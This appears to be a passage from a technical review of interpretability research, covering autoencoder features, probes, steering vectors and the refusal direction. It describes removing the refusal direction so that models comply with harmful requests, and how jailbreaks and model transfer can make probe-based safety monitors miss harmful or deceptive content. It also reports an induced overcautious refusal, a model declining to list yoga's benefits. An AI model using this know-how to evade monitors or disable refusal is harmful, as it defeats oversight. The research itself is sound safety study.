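Even if autoencoders trained from different seeds agreed perfectly, researchers would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no simpler parts). They tested completeness by adding entries from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. An entry that lowers the reconstruction error contributes something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises it duplicates what is already there. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary for GPT-2, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half its size.

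Other entries in larger dictionaries are more specific versions of entries in smaller ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one entry for "red", while a larger one has separate entries for "crimson" and "scarlet".

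To test whether an autoencoder's features can be broken into smaller ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It expressed the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

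The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so they may not fully capture "Einstein". Somebody also chose the second autoencoder's size, and a third could try to split its entries again. Still, the second autoencoder's directions closely resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size trained on GPT-2's hidden states. Dictionaries of different sizes therefore seem to describe the same structure at different levels of detail, as a language with three colour words and one with eleven describe the same colours.

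### Features in different models

Cosines can't match features between two different models, so researchers compare how features relate to one another, or when they are active on the same text. Lim and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues (2024) found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a result about the spaces that the features span. As the hue circle shows, such spaces can be similar even if many individual features have no counterpart. So the finding doesn't conflict with the low agreement between seeds, and it isn't evidence for a shared list of features.

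Lim and colleagues also found that the signs of a stable feature carry over between models. A classifier trained to recognise stable features in Pythia 70M ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 77% of the time in GPT-2, a model from a different family. A classifier trained on GPT-2's features did so 82% of the time. So the same kinds of feature may be reproducible in different models, whether or not the features themselves are the same.

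### When theory guarantees recovery

Song and colleagues use a theorem from research on sparse dictionaries. It has two conditions: no two different codes with at most k active directions can give the same hidden state, and the data must be varied enough. If both hold, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with k active directions are the same, except for the order and length of the directions. The dictionary of a, b and c meets the first condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because 3a + 4b and 5c both equal (3, 4).

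The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of k × C² hidden states, where C is the number of ways to choose k directions from the dictionary. For 16,384 directions and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³ hidden states. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The condition on codes also fails when three hue directions lie in one plane, or when the dictionary contains "blue", "square" and a "blue square" direction that is the sum of the other two. Real autoencoders also don't reconstruct hidden states perfectly.

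Joshi and colleagues get a guarantee from more manageable data with their sparse shift autoencoder, which rewrites the difference between the final hidden states of two texts. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three of them change. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The hidden state is a linear function of the concepts.
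- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the hidden state has numbers.
- The changes, taken together, cover all of these directions.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The first three assumptions determine the concept changes up to an invertible matrix. The fourth reduces this to reordering and rescaling, provided the autoencoder may use no more changes per pair, on average, than there really are. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in colour, a third only in texture, and a third in both, by unrelated amounts. The true description has (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 changes per pair. If we turn both directions by 45 degrees, nearly every pair has two changes, so the limit excludes this description. But if colour and texture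 always changed together, both descriptions would have two changes per pair, and the limit would exclude neither.

Language models probably meet these assumptions only in part. Varied pairs of texts are easy to collect, but words don't change by continuous amounts. Suppose one of six pairs differs only in colour, one only in texture and four in both, and every change is exactly one unit. The true description then has an average of 1.67 changes per pair, while the one turned by 45 degrees has 1.33, because each double change lies along a single direction. The wrong description therefore satisfies the limit more easily. Nobody knows the true average number of changes in real text. And if a model represents hue as a loop, colour is not a single quantity with one direction. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless report good recovery of concepts on several language datasets, so the method seems to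 work despite some violations.

Their proof also assumes that the texts came from a definite set of concepts. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but they make a similar assumption, that all the best solutions contain the same features. We can use such theorems to work out when a tool would find the true features if there are any, but they give us no reason to believe that true features exist.

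### One true set, or several good ones?

Someone who believes in a true set can blame the tools for most of the disagreement. Small dictionaries leave features out because they have no room, and large ones combine features because doing so lowers the penalty. The features that matter most to GPT-2's predictions mostly reappear, and they largely vanish when the weights are random. On this view, better training will find the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues have already built more stable dictionaries by pooling the entries of several runs, keeping the most common ones and briefly retraining, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

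Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the runs had the same design and dictionary size. If the penalty favours a "blue square" feature, runs from every seed may learn it. Designers can also increase agreement by adding constraints, just as fixing some of word2vec's vectors in advance makes the others unique but no more correct.

The other view is that different decompositions suit different purposes. An entry for Einstein helps show what information a model encodes about him, while entries for "scientist" and "Germany" are better for studying how it groups people. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, though they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. For a dictionary of fixed design and size, the evidence supports the view that the data determine a large core of features, and that for others only a shared region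 is reproducible. There is no comparable evidence for one correct dictionary size.

How the rest of the network uses a hidden state could still favour one decomposition in particular cases. If the next step is a dot product, its result for a blue square is the result for blue plus the result for square, and both dictionaries describe the computation equally well. But a later layer might respond to blue squares in a way that it doesn't respond to other blue things or other squares. The combination would then be a unit in the network's computation, and a dictionary without an entry for it would miss part of that computation.

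## What can be claimed from a direction found in one trained model?

Suppose a researcher averages a language model's hidden states over many texts about red things, does the same for things of other colours, and subtracts the second average from the first. She calls the resulting vector the "red" direction and makes five statements about it:

1. Red can be read out linearly from the hidden states.
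2. The angle between the red direction and a blue direction found in the same way is 80 degrees.
3. The red direction has a length of 3.
4. Adding it to a hidden state changes the output.
5. Other models have it too.

All five could be true of her vector, but each needs different evidence.

### The four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a representation should name the object, the procedure that yields it, the property asserted of it, and the changes under which two representations count as the same. In the second statement, the object is a pair of directions, the procedure is subtracting averages, and the property is an angle of 80 degrees. The statement holds in every version of the network if rotations are the only changes allowed, but it can fail if tripling one number in every vector is also allowed, because that can change the angle.

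The procedure can also fail. Principal component analysis, a common alternative to subtracting averages, returns the direction in which the hidden states vary most. If their first number has a variance of 4 and their second a variance of 1, it returns the first axis. Tripling the second number raises its variance to 9, so the analysis returns the second axis instead. Subtracting averages avoids this problem because the difference is stretched along with the hidden states.

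Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the widest set of changes under which it stays true, since almost any claim holds if few enough changes are allowed. The set must include every function-preserving change that the architecture allows at the point where the researcher reads the vectors. Otherwise the claim could be true of one network and false of another that computes exactly the same function. The table gives the main entries from their list of common measures.

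| Changes it survives | Properties |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift of all vectors | How many independent directions there are, which subspace they span, whether one subspace lies inside another |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | Angles and cosines between directions, nearest neighbours by distance, CKA |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts only | Lengths, distances, the size of an added vector, the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

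The usual definitions of a linear feature need only the first row, but much of the evidence researchers offer for such features consists of cosines, which are in the second row.

Sometimes there is a better measure than cosine similarity. Cosines between attention keys are arbitrary, so Yao and colleagues suggest measuring how much the attention scores change, on average, when one key replaces another. Changes that preserve the network's function don't alter those scores, so they don't affect this measure.

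### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each number in a hidden state. A probe for "red" multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "red". A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a hidden state to push the output towards a concept. Both lists are as long as the hidden state, so researchers often compare them by cosine similarity or use one in place of the other.

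But they change in opposite ways. Suppose the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1), and we triple the second number of every hidden state. The steering vector must become (1, 3) to have the same effect as before, and the probe must become (1, 1/3) to give the same totals. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, although both work exactly as before. Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently across all such versions of a network. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which is an extra assumption wherever the network's outputs don't determine the angles.

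There is also a statistical reason to keep the two apart, and it applies even where the angles are fixed. Suppose texts about red things differ from other texts by (1, 1) on average. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. Because the second number is noisier, the best probe gives it only a ninth of the weight it gives the first, so the probe is (1, 1/9). Adding this probe to a hidden state would move the second number only a ninth as far as the first, although red texts differ from other texts equally in both on average.

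In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared probing and steering in three chat models from different families. They tested a series of directions that runs from a good probe to the plain difference of averages. The best probes ranked a true answer above a false one, or a positive review above a negative one, 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of averages. But the difference of averages was better for steering toward true answers. At strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, the best probe shifted the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages, and directions between the two steered better than either, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

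### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported the best-known direction of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at several positions after the instruction, then kept the vector that worked best on separate examples.

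In one experiment, they added this vector at full length to the hidden states of a single layer, and the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. In a second experiment, they scaled the vector to length 1 and removed each hidden state's component along it, at every layer and position. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues conclude that a single direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal.

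Yao and colleagues object that the two experiments concern different things. The first uses a displacement, whose length matters, and the second uses only the line on which it lies. They consider the joint conclusion stronger than what either experiment establishes.

The removal also depends on angles. If a hidden state is (2, 0) and the refusal direction is (1, 1), removing the component along that direction leaves (1, −1). In a version of the model with the second number tripled, the direction is (1, 3), and the removal leaves (1.8, −0.6). In the original coordinates that is (1.8, −0.2) rather than (1, −1), so the intervention is different. Arditi and colleagues worked in the residual stream, where the normalisation in current models rules out nearly all such stretching. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine either result and applies mainly to the word "single".

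Later work gives more reason to doubt that only one direction can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear. The directions differed, but steering along them had much the same effect on how often the models refused. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal.

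### Facts about one network

A trained network has definite weights. If the angle between red and blue is 80 degrees in those weights, that is a fact about that network, whatever other versions might exist. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is a fact about the particular run and the procedure that produced it, not about the function that the network computes. To claim more, researchers have to show that the angle is stable across seeds and training runs, which they rarely do.

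The researcher could attribute the angle to the training recipe if five runs gave angles between 78 and 82 degrees, but if they ranged from 50 to 110, she could report it only for her own network. Agreement between runs wouldn't make the angle a property of the function, because part of the training procedure, such as a penalty on large weights, could produce the same angle every time. Someone who wants to control one particular network, however, may not care about other runs.

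### Carrying a direction to another model

The fifth statement, that other models have the red direction too, could mean that the direction still works after a learned map carries it into them, but it can't mean that they contain the same list of numbers.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps, plus a shift, between their three models, using 12,800 ordinary texts with no labels for truth or sentiment. To carry a steering vector from model A to model B, they multiplied it by the map from A to B. To carry a probe from A to B, they used the map from B to A, which amounts to translating B's hidden state into A's space and applying A's probe there. They report that steering vectors and probes each transfer well only under their own rule, so the distinction between them matters in practice.

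| Concept | Performance that carried probes kept | Effect that carried steering vectors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "Unknown" (the model finds no correct answer) | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The percentages compare each carried vector with one made in the receiving model, and those for probes count only performance above chance. For truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept more than steering vectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since probes near a perfect score have little room to differ. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and were still ahead in 9 of 12. But nine comparisons were inconclusive under the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed beforehand. The maps also fitted the test texts less well than ordinary text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

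Other studies moved directions between models of the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, where they reached similar accuracy without retraining. It also moved steering vectors that change the language of a reply between two sizes of Gemma. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from two small Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter version, using a map fitted to their readout vectors. The effects mostly followed similar trends. Models in one family have much the same design and training data, so these results are weaker evidence that models in general share a direction.

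A rotation would be a stricter test than a general linear map, because it preserves angles. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts and tests it on others, using random directions and shuffled pairs for comparison. It concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. If that is right, an angle such as the one between red and blue might be roughly the same in many models.

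### If any map is allowed

Linear maps are restrictive, since some features, such as hue, may not lie along a line. But allowing non-linear maps creates a worse problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map that turns the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

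Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. They assume that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Large language models seem to meet these conditions approximately.

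In one experiment, the models read a sentence in which Kristi gives something to a friend, Juana, and had to name the recipient. The algorithm first records the order in which the names appear, then picks one. With a flexible map, it matched the behaviour of untrained Pythia models under such replacements 100% of the time. Those models have random weights and can't do the task, so the match evidently came from the map.

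The same paper contains two partial replies. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data, so testing on new material exposes some false matches. The success of linear maps also roughly tracked the network's own learning, which suggests that they reveal something the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network. The researcher's first statement therefore needs the word "linearly", because a flexible enough classifier could find red in any network that gives every word a different vector, and it could equally find words with an even number of letters.

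### Counting rival explanations

Many explanations of how even a tiny network produces its output may pass strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Searching for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, they found 85. The units in each part could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 interpretations in all. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network, all of which passed the replacement test perfectly.

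The median number of interpretations in the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the count, but only up to four tasks.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Williams and colleagues defend a related view, explanatory pluralism, by pointing to biology, where researchers study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. This argument works well for features at different levels of detail, but it is less convincing here because Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the kind of explanation in advance and still found explanations that contradict one another. They suggest stricter criteria, such as showing that the parts an explanation leaves out have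 no effect. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, although a larger network that recognises handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

### Grading the five statements

| Statement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Red can be read out linearly | A linear probe that works on new texts, including texts without the word "red" |
| Its angle to blue is 80 degrees | A layer where the architecture fixes angles; to say more than "in this network", several seeds |
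| Its length is 3 | A comparison with the typical size of hidden states at that layer |
| Adding it changes the output | A comparison with random vectors that disturb unrelated text equally |
| Other models have it | A map fitted on other texts, and a separate test in each model for reading and for steering |

The first statement stays true under any invertible linear transformation, so it is the safest of the five. The main risk is that the probe has learned to detect the word "red" instead of the colour, so the test should include texts about ripe tomatoes and fire engines that never use the word.

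The angle between two directions is a fact about the network in the residual stream of a typical model, but it may not be among attention keys. An angle of 80 degrees has a cosine of 0.17, about eleven times the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so it would be a mistake to call the two directions almost unrelated.

A length of 3 means very little by itself. An engineer can double everything the layers write into the residual stream, and the normalisation before each layer cancels the change. Models also differ in scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA model, the numbers in the hidden states had a standard deviation of about 0.1 among texts of the same class, while in their Gemma model it was between 63 and 84. Adding a vector of length 3 could be a large change in the LLaMA model and a negligible one in the Gemma model.

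The fourth statement is easy to satisfy, since any large enough push changes the output. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer more of the questions they had previously got wrong with low confidence. The increases were 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions with the same side effect. This is evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the models normally use it or that no other direction would work as well.

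The evidence supports a modest version of the fifth statement, which is that a direction keeps much of its usefulness when a linear map transfers it to some other models.

### Monitors for refusal and deception

Developers would like to use probes as monitors that detect from a model's hidden states when it is about to do something harmful or deceptive. Such a monitor relies mainly on the first kind of statement, and only for the network it monitors. It works equally well if the numbers are arbitrary or if another seed would have produced a different direction. But further training can move the direction, so the developer has to test the monitor again after every update.

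It is harder to know what the monitor detects. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the refusal direction might then miss the request, while one that reads the harmfulness direction could still detect it.

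Researchers looking for a deception direction first have to decide what counts as deception. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe separates true answers from false ones, but a model can say something false by mistake and can mislead people with true statements. Williams and colleagues say it is still an open question what deception is and whether current models have the internal states it requires. Until researchers can label examples of deception reliably, a probe may learn something that only tends to accompany it. The "unknown" probe's results are a small warning of this kind, because it flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. It was therefore weakest on the errors a user would find most convincing.

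A monitor moved to a new model can also miss more harmful texts than the transfer rates suggest. Suppose its probe ranks a harmful text above a harmless one 97% of the time on the original model and 90% of the time on the new one, so it keeps 85% of its performance above chance. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the alarm to go off for 1% of harmless texts on each model, the monitor catches 63% of harmful texts on the original model and about 30% on the new one. A developer with enough labelled examples for the new model would do better to train a new probe.
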